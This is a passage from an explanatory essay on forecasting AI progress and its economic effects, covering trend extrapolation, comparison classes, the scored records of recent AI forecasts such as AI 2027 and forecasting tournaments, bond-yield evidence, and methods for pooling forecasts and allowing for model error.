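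Farmer and Lafond's own extrapolation, by contrast, was too high. They calculated that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which is now out of reach. They had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential. The solar case is a good reason not to assume that a long-running trend is about to stop, but it gives little reason to expect the fastest version of that trend to continue until it has transformed the whole market.

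Aircraft speed is the standard example of a trend that stopped. The DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 600. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners in 2024 would have flown at 16,200 miles an hour, almost fast enough to orbit the Earth. Instead, they fly slightly slower than the 707 did. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which makes faster flight expensive, and many countries banned sonic booms over land. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but too few people would pay for it, and airlines retired it in 2003.

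*The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in transport, new materials and medicines would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the only area where they would have expected too little. A trend can end for lack of customers long before it reaches a physical limit, so a forecaster who extends one should also ask whether customers will keep paying for more.

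### Choosing the comparison class

A comparison class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Suppose somebody predicts in 2026 that AI will run most medical experiments by 2040. Kahn and Wiener's record suggests a chance of about 80% if we count this as a forecast about computers, but less than 50% if we count it as a forecast about medicine. The choice of class alone changes the estimate by at least 30 percentage points.

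The choice of comparison also affects forecasts of growth. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier major technologies, none of which doubled growth, will think a doubling unlikely. One who compares it with products whose costs fell exponentially would expect AI to keep getting cheaper, and might conclude that it will soon be everywhere. These comparisons are about different questions, because falling costs make wide use more likely but don't determine how much growth will rise.

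A reference class is more convincing when its members share the cause that matters for the forecast. Designing a medical experiment and running it on patients depend on different things, so it makes sense to split a prediction about medical experiments and use a different class for each part. It also helps to choose the class before working out what it implies. If several reasonable classes give very different answers, the base rate is uncertain, and quoting only one would hide that.

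### Applying the record to AI

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how much a short record increases forecast error. METR's measurements of AI time horizons go back about seven years. If a seven-year record and a 70-year record had shocks of the same size, the error from using the shorter one would be only about 12% larger for a two-year forecast, but 84% larger for a 25-year forecast. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes a constant drift, and the doubling time for AI seems to have changed within those seven years. It is therefore reasonable to extend the trend in AI capability for two years, but not to 2050.

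Some long-range questions about AI may be easier to forecast than others. The spread of nuclear weapons was predictable partly because a country needs years of visible preparation to build them. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, so forecasters may be able to estimate fairly well how much computing power will be available in 2030. Predicting what firms and governments will do with it seems more like the question about borders, where specialists had no advantage. Forecasts about computers have a good record, which is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI capability but not for forecasts of AI's effects on society.

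The poor general record of forecasts is a reason to be less sure of any forecast, including a forecast of ordinary growth. Sceptics sometimes cite it as a reason to expect little change, but forecasters have erred in both directions. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, Wise found that predictions of no change did no better than the rest, and the IEA's solar scenarios were too low.

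For example, suppose an economist's median forecast for growth in 2035 is 2.5%, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 1.5% to 3.5%, but only half of past outcomes (an invented figure) fell inside ranges like this one, when 80% should have. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the economist should make the range about 1.9 times as wide, or 0.6% to 4.4%. The median stays at 2.5%, but the chances of growth above 4% and below 1% each rise from about 3% to 16%.

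## Checking the record of recent AI forecasts

Since 2021, hundreds of people have made predictions about AI whose target dates have now passed. Most were about test scores or company revenue one to three years ahead. Hardly any were about economic growth or employment.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects. Both scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected. Their predictions were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts' forecasts were even lower, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

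The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about AI results that came sooner than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to what happened, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

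| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. All four questions depended on how fast large language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise counted four times. A single surprise of this size would favour the experts by only about three to one. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. In Steinhardt's contests, the experts had done worse than the forecasters.

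The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. This may be partly because climate technology advanced slowly and the experts had expected more from it than the superforecasters had. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Someone who tends to expect change will do well on AI and badly on carbon capture, so their overall score is weak evidence of how well they judge AI.

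Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI tests, so its good overall score is no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with those views, so the scores haven't settled the dispute. Only a few of the 38 scored questions were about AI, so the scores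 mostly measure judgement on other subjects.

### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, a group of 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Many found the survey through a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
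|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

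*Starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced after the survey had opened.*

Forecasters overestimated the coding score and underestimated the cybersecurity score by 20 points. Four of the five test results were above the median forecast, but that is weak evidence of a general bias. If each result independently had an even chance of being above the forecast, at least four of the five would be above it 19% of the time.

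The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and applying that growth to Epoch AI's figure gives about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the error, and underestimated growth accounts for the rest.

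Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

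Even very good forecasters also underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher, who placed third, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was too optimistic about almost every test except FrontierMath, yet predicted revenue of only $17 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Accuracy in predicting test scores a year ahead is therefore little help in choosing between long-range views.

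### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants and ends in December 2027 with superintelligence. In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses coding agents to speed up its own research. The Chinese government concentrates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and AI programmers surpass the best human ones in early 2027. AI then takes over the research and improves very quickly.

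The authors published their first grades in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The results varied widely:

- They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
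- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.
- The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published. They later found an error in that graph, and the pace was 104% of a corrected version.

The overall figure of 65% comes from averaging the categories, while averaging the 15 predictions one by one gives 75%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven all scored 100% and the other eight, in four further categories, all scored 55% (invented figures). Averaging the predictions would then give 76%, while averaging the categories would give only 64%. The authors prefer to average categories because they are more sure about computing power than about what it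 will make possible.

Choosing 65% or 75% as the pace of progress relative to the scenario makes only a modest difference to dates. In the scenario, the year of very rapid progress begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. Those 21 months become 32 at 65% of the pace and 28 at 75%. The assumption that the pace stays constant matters more. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the start from late 2027 to mid-2028.

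The forecasters judged that most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 were on track too, but some were easy to get right. They admit that one long passage on how companies train models was already true when they published it. A more testable prediction was that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real gap between the top American companies was at most about two months.

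The blog Second Thoughts objected that the overall grade gave too little weight to the most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research. The prediction for that quantity scored only 17%. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, replied that their estimate of the starting level had been too high. To use invented numbers, suppose they thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.6 times by February 2026, while the true figures were 1.05 and 1.35. The speed-up would have grown by 0.3, exactly as predicted, but it would have ended only 0.05 above their assumed starting point, so the prediction would score 17%. The reply is reasonable, although nobody can observe this quantity directly and the revised estimates are also their own.

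Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on the original timelines and expected slower progress than the main authors did. In their *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), they found the parallels with real events unnerving. The scenario's AI becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic gave much the same account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Anthropic also limited access to that model to about 40 organisations, while the scenario's company starts keeping its best model to itself in January 2027.

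Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, a company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the US government labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a different event with a similar theme. A reader who accepts matches this loose will find many in any detailed story. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many of the story's details came true.

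In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. This may not mean that progress had sped up, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which had been behind, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. The worst miss was public attention, measured by how many Americans named AI as a top issue. The group had also expected China to consolidate its AI projects by then, but saw no sign of it.

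*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests that its measure of public attention may be a poor one, because AI seemed much more prominent to its authors than it had a year earlier. A reader objected that the authors mostly meet people who are already interested in AI. One author agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the measure more than his impression.

None of these grades test the scenario's central claim, that AI research will speed up enormously once AI does most of it. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier process make similar predictions for the period before AI becomes far more capable. Lifland thinks careful measurement could separate the two views sooner. METR tried to do this by investigating research at Anthropic, but the range of its estimate of the speed-up is too wide to show which view is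 right.

### Other long scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, the boom in chatbots and models that reason step by step. Kokotajlo acknowledges that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The successes are impressive, but they are part of the reason people still read the scenario. If a hundred people had written scenarios in 2021, the best would look prescient even if all the writers were equally skilled.

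Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, had a mixed record after two years. Investment in data centres had grown even faster than he projected. He had suggested that AI revenue could reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but according to Second Thoughts, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $60 billion that spring.

Aschenbrenner also expected freely downloadable models to fall far behind, but Chinese downloadable models stayed within months of the best American systems. His prediction was right if he meant only that the very best models would stay private, but wrong if he meant that downloadable ones would stop mattering. His best-known forecasts were that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Those dates have not yet passed.

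### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She graded them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% likely | By August | 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
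| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival | No |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Yes | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably |

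Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten yes-or-no results are too few to support such a precise figure. If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be possible by December. In August the counts were about three and arguably one, with more than four months to go. But the Epoch Capabilities Index points to a similar figure. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, and it had reached 174 by November, a rise one-third larger than she predicted.

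The differences between areas are more informative. AI did far better in mathematics than Cotra expected, while nobody had reported an AI system organising a wedding. A proof checker can confirm a proof immediately, but organising a wedding involves caterers, guests and months of small decisions. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

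METR's result in May 2026 already suggested that LEAP's experts had been too cautious about software. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year therefore implied one doubling about every seven months. A forecaster who had assumed the faster rate of one doubling every four months would have predicted about 6.3 hours. The accuracy of the experts' forecast may remain unclear, because METR's tests contain too few long tasks.

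A distant deadline can hide a large error in timing. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, as Murphy and colleagues report. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. The 60% forecast looks good on whether this would happen by 2040, but if the chance were the same every year, it would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026.

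In another case, extending a trend worked better than asking people. AI systems' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* calculated that they could match superforecasters in around a year. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by mid-2026. LEAP's superforecasters and experts had given median dates of 2028 and 2030, respectively, for AI beating the benchmark. Those dates now look late, although AI would have to beat people, not just match them.

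### How the sceptics have done

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions than enthusiasts, so their record is harder to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) is an exception. It predicts that AI will level off and lists what AI will still be unable to do, or will not have changed, by the end of 2027.

One of those predictions has already failed. Lunt thought AI would not produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but in 2026 it solved famous open problems in mathematics. Sceptics were not alone in this mistake, since a co-author of *AI 2027* commented on *My AI Predictions for 2027* and agreed with most of the list, including this prediction. AI has not levelled off so far either, as the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 20 points in about a year.

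Lunt's predictions about AI's effects have held up better. Lunt expected AI to take large numbers of jobs in only a few fields. The employment data so far are compatible with this, although hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has weakened. Lunt also doubted that AI made programmers even 25% more productive. A later METR study found a speed-up of 4 to 20%, but METR suspected that this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold, which is probably too high, so it is still unclear whether Lunt was right about productivity.

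A forecaster can also be sceptical of a date without expecting AI to stall. Anthropic has officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of that at about 6%, but describes AI that powerful as more likely than not within ten years. Anthropic's forecast comes due within months, and whether people judge it correct could depend on how strictly they read the definition of "powerful AI".

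It is too early to judge scepticism about AI's effect on the economy, because most forecasts of rapid growth were about later years and the effect Acemoglu expects is too small to see in national data. The clearest failure of scepticism about AI so far is the 2.3% chance superforecasters gave to an AI winning an olympiad gold medal.

### Is there a pattern by type of question?

Cotra describes it as conventional wisdom that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness. The scored forecasts support only part of this.

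| Type of question | Forecasts too low | Forecasts close or mixed | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Contests for 2022 and 2023; 2022 tournament; Cotra for 2026 | 2025 survey | *AI 2027* on coding; Cotra for 2025 |
| AI company revenue | 2025 survey; Cotra for 2025 | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* |
| Practical tasks | – | Cotra for 2026 | – |
| Public attention | – | – | 2025 survey; Cotra for 2025; *AI 2027* |
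| Growth and employment | None due yet | None due yet | None due yet |

Forecasts of test scores were much too low until 2023, mixed in 2025 and somewhat low again in 2026. A forecaster who added a large upward correction because of the early surprises would have been wrong about coding scores in 2025. Revenue contradicts the second half of the conventional wisdom, because companies and consumers paid more for AI than most forecasters expected. But revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since firms may pay for tools they later abandon. Second Thoughts calls AI revenue remarkably high for a young technology but low for systems with such impressive test scores.

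The three forecasts seem to have erred most consistently about public attention, but they are far from independent. Cotra was one of the survey's respondents, and the forecasts used similar polling questions over overlapping periods, so they are closer to one observation than three.

The same problem affects the whole record. If the errors of *n* forecasts all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging them gives only as much information as

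*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than two. One unexpectedly good model can raise a dozen test scores in the same month. Forecasters also influence one another. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how opinion swung towards early AGI at the start of 2025, away from it later that year and back again in early 2026, while AI itself improved steadily. Scores from several different years are therefore more useful than many scores from one year.

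The longest yearly record comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The authors grade their own predictions, so it helps to check how much the success rate depends on the partly right ones. The rate is 48% if they all count as wrong and 67% if they all count as right. Half the results in the latest year were partly right, so that year's rate depends even more on how they are counted. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so we can't tell from the record whether the authors were overconfident.

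They were right more often about companies' products and behaviour (75%, with half credit for partial results) than about investment or geopolitics (38% each). But they had made only four predictions in each of the last two areas, so one more success would have raised 38% to as much as 63%. They found that many of their misses had the direction right but expected the change too soon. For example, in 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade conflict within a year, and it did so by 2022.

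People also choose questions because the answers seem uncertain or exciting. The State of AI Report leaves out predictions that nothing unusual will happen, because they would score well but be of no interest. Test designers pick tasks that existing AI does poorly, and companies then work to improve their scores on them. Progress on a popular test may therefore be faster than progress on work that nobody tests. Drawing questions at random from a long list of occupations and industries, including many where forecasters expect no change, would give a fairer sample.

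The biggest gap is in the last row of the table. More of the 2022 tournament's questions can be scored in 2030, including ones on the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and on the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. These will be among the first chances to check whether people who were right about AI's test scores were also right about its effect on the economy.

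## Combining forecasts into a probability

Nobody has a scored record of forecasts on AI and economic growth yet, so a reader who wants a probability has to build one from sources that disagree. One example is the question of whether US growth will exceed 5% a year for two consecutive years by 2035. The two-year requirement is there to exclude a rebound from a recession. One economist extends the historical trend and estimates a 1% chance. Another builds a model in which AI does research and estimates a 50% chance. The reader can't check either estimate for years, but can work out how much weight to give each one.

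### How much weight a source deserves

A forecaster's good record counts mainly on questions similar to the ones behind that record. If Ana and Ben forecast the same event, and Ana gives the actual outcome twice the probability Ben does, her weight relative to his should double. Three separate results like that would turn equal weights into 8 to 1. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the actual AI test results, so they deserve extra weight on capability but not on growth.

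Knowledge is specific to a subject, so a reader can take the chance of very capable AI from one source and its likely effect on economic growth from another. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may know a great deal about the next models and nothing about how hospitals buy software.

Incentives matter most when they favor the forecast. An AI company gains when investors expect rapid progress, so a prediction of slow adoption from that company would deserve more attention than one of fast adoption. An economist who has argued for twenty years that technology changes growth slowly also has something to lose by changing their view.

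Selection can make agreement within a field look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graduates expect AI to transform the economy within a decade, and 50 of them take jobs in AI. Of the other 900, 18 do. About 74% of the people in the field then expect a transformation, although nobody learned anything by joining. The views of people who joined for other reasons, or who changed their minds after joining, are better evidence.

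Forecasts that share an input should get less weight in an average than independent ones. Suppose four studies put AI's contribution to growth at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 3 percentage points a year, and the three low ones use the same estimate of how much work firms will automate. The plain average is 0.9 points. Counting the three low studies as one source raises it to 1.6. A fair answer is somewhere between, because the three studies also reflect some independent choices.

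### What bond yields reveal

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might avoid some of these problems. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using real interest rates, which are what lenders earn on top of inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases savings become scarcer and borrowers must pay more for them. In the simplest version of the theory,

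*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is growth in consumption per person. Impatience, *ρ*, includes the yearly risk of extinction, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

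Even if the theory is right, low interest rates rule out less than they seem to. Suppose there is a probability *p* that within 30 years people will either be dead or be so rich that a bond's payout is worth almost nothing to them. A 30-year bond is then worth 1 − *p* times its usual price, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30. A 50% chance adds 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss. A 20% chance adds only 0.7 points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide.

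Real rates have since risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that US 30-year real yields were around 3% in August, close to an 18-year high. Expectations of transformative AI could explain this, but so could other factors. Large technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP, and central banks had stopped buying bonds.

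Two sell-offs of AI shares that autumn offered a partial test. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that the yield on ten-year borrowing starting ten years later did not fall during the early November sell-off, and he blames government debt for the high yields. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields tumbled when AI shares fell in October. Hopes for AI may have been holding yields up before the October drop, or frightened investors may have wanted a safe place for their money.

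*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) provides better evidence than a comparison of two events because it examines US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner. Investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, but yields moved in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, a simple model of this kind implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

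A different theory could explain the falls. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less, so they save more.

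Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another difficulty by pointing out that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If growth keeps bringing new kinds of goods, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become, in which case they would have no reason to save less.

Investors who expect transformative AI may also have little reason to bet on interest rates. The bet pays off only if millions of other people start saving less while money still matters. Buying shares in AI companies is a more natural bet, but share prices also depend on profits, competition and the risk of disaster.

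If the sign of the effect is in doubt, the level of interest rates can't support a precise probability. Low rates are some evidence that investors don't see explosive growth or extinction as nearly certain, but very little evidence about whether the chance is 2% or 15%.

### AI systems and crowds as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that settle within months. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions and narrowly beat the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Choosing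 the ten best bots after the event may overstate their skill, if the choice rests partly on questions where they were lucky.

In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, the best AI system came third in spring 2026. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer contest at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

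The main attraction of these systems is their low price. Astral Codex Ten asked one whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7%. Another company's system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040. Their agreement is reassuring, but both systems probably learned from much the same text and searched the same web, so their answers are not independent.

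An AI forecast may also repeat a market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions for which forecasters receive a prediction market's current price. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The median superforecaster was one of two that came close. A reader who averages the market price with an AI forecast based on it is mostly counting the price twice.

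Crowds work because individual errors partly cancel. For any group,

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the forecasts

If growth turns out to be 4% and three people forecast 2%, 3% and 10%, their average of 5% misses by one percentage point. Their average squared error is 13.7 and the variance of their forecasts is 12.7. The difference, 1, is the squared error of the average forecast. If the other two had copied the person who said 10%, the variance would be zero and the average would miss by six points. Letting forecasters see the crowd's answer before they give their own reduces the variance, but not necessarily the crowd's error. A crowd's forecast can also move because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

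### Averaging medians or pooling distributions

Suppose five people forecast growth in 2035, each with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Four have a median of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The fifth has a median of 8% and a standard deviation of 4 points. There are several ways to combine these forecasts.

| Method | Median | Chance above 5% | Chance above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the middle forecaster | 2.0% | 0.1% | almost zero |
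| Average the five forecasts at each percentile | 3.2% | 13% | 0.001% |
| Pool the five distributions | 2.3% | 16% | 6% |

Pooling means averaging the probabilities that the forecasters give to each outcome, which is equivalent to picking one of the five at random and adopting that person's forecast. The fifth forecaster gives a 31% chance to growth above 10%, which adds about 6 percentage points to the pooled probability. Averaging the percentiles instead produces a distribution that none of the five holds, with a median of 3.2% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Under that distribution, growth above 10% is almost impossible, even though one of the five forecasters considers it a serious possibility.

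Pooling is usually better for someone who cares about extreme outcomes, because it keeps the tails. But one badly reasoned forecast can supply the whole tail. If the fifth forecaster had misread the question, the 6% would be worthless, so it helps to find out which forecasters produced a tail and why.

Averaging forecasts can also move the probability too little when people hold different evidence. Suppose two doctors both start from a 10% chance that a patient has a disease, and each raises it to 30% after a different, independent test. The average is 30%, but both tests together imply 62%. If the doctors had read the same test, 30% would be right. Forecasters of AI mostly read the same benchmark results and few growth models, so there is seldom a good reason to make the combined forecast more extreme than their average.

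### Doubt about the model itself

A very low probability from a model is only as reliable as the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the argument as a formula. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of an event *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a one in a billion chance, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

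Ord and colleagues separate three kinds of mistake. The underlying theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one type of lithium. The calculation can also be wrong. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

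Long arguments offer more chances for a mistake. A safety study for an American particle collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of a disaster at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a real flaw. The estimated risk was still very low after the correction, but the original figure had implied far more certainty than the argument could support.

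Doubt about the model usually raises a probability that is close to zero, because nearly any alternative is higher, and lowers one that is close to 100%. Someone who gets 90% from a model, thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong, and would answer 20% if it is, should say 69%.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters for particle colliders only because the stakes are enormous, but arguments about AI and growth are so much less secure that the correction matters even for everyday decisions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a probability low enough for doubt about its argument to dominate the final estimate. A reader who takes the figure as 1%, sees a 20% chance that the argument fails, and would give 15% in that case should answer 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%. The paper's appendix also cites low interest rates as evidence, so a reader who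 counts the bond market separately counts the same evidence twice.

A second argument for a forecast helps only if it could hold when the first one fails. Three growth models that all assume AI can't do research could all fail for the same reason, so their agreement would hardly reduce doubt about the forecast.

Some forecasters already adjust their models' results to allow for mistakes or overconfidence. Lifland's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for AI that codes better than the best people, but he used 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but one of Lifland's co-authors on the model lowered this to 60%, partly because 70% seemed too confident.

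### A worked example

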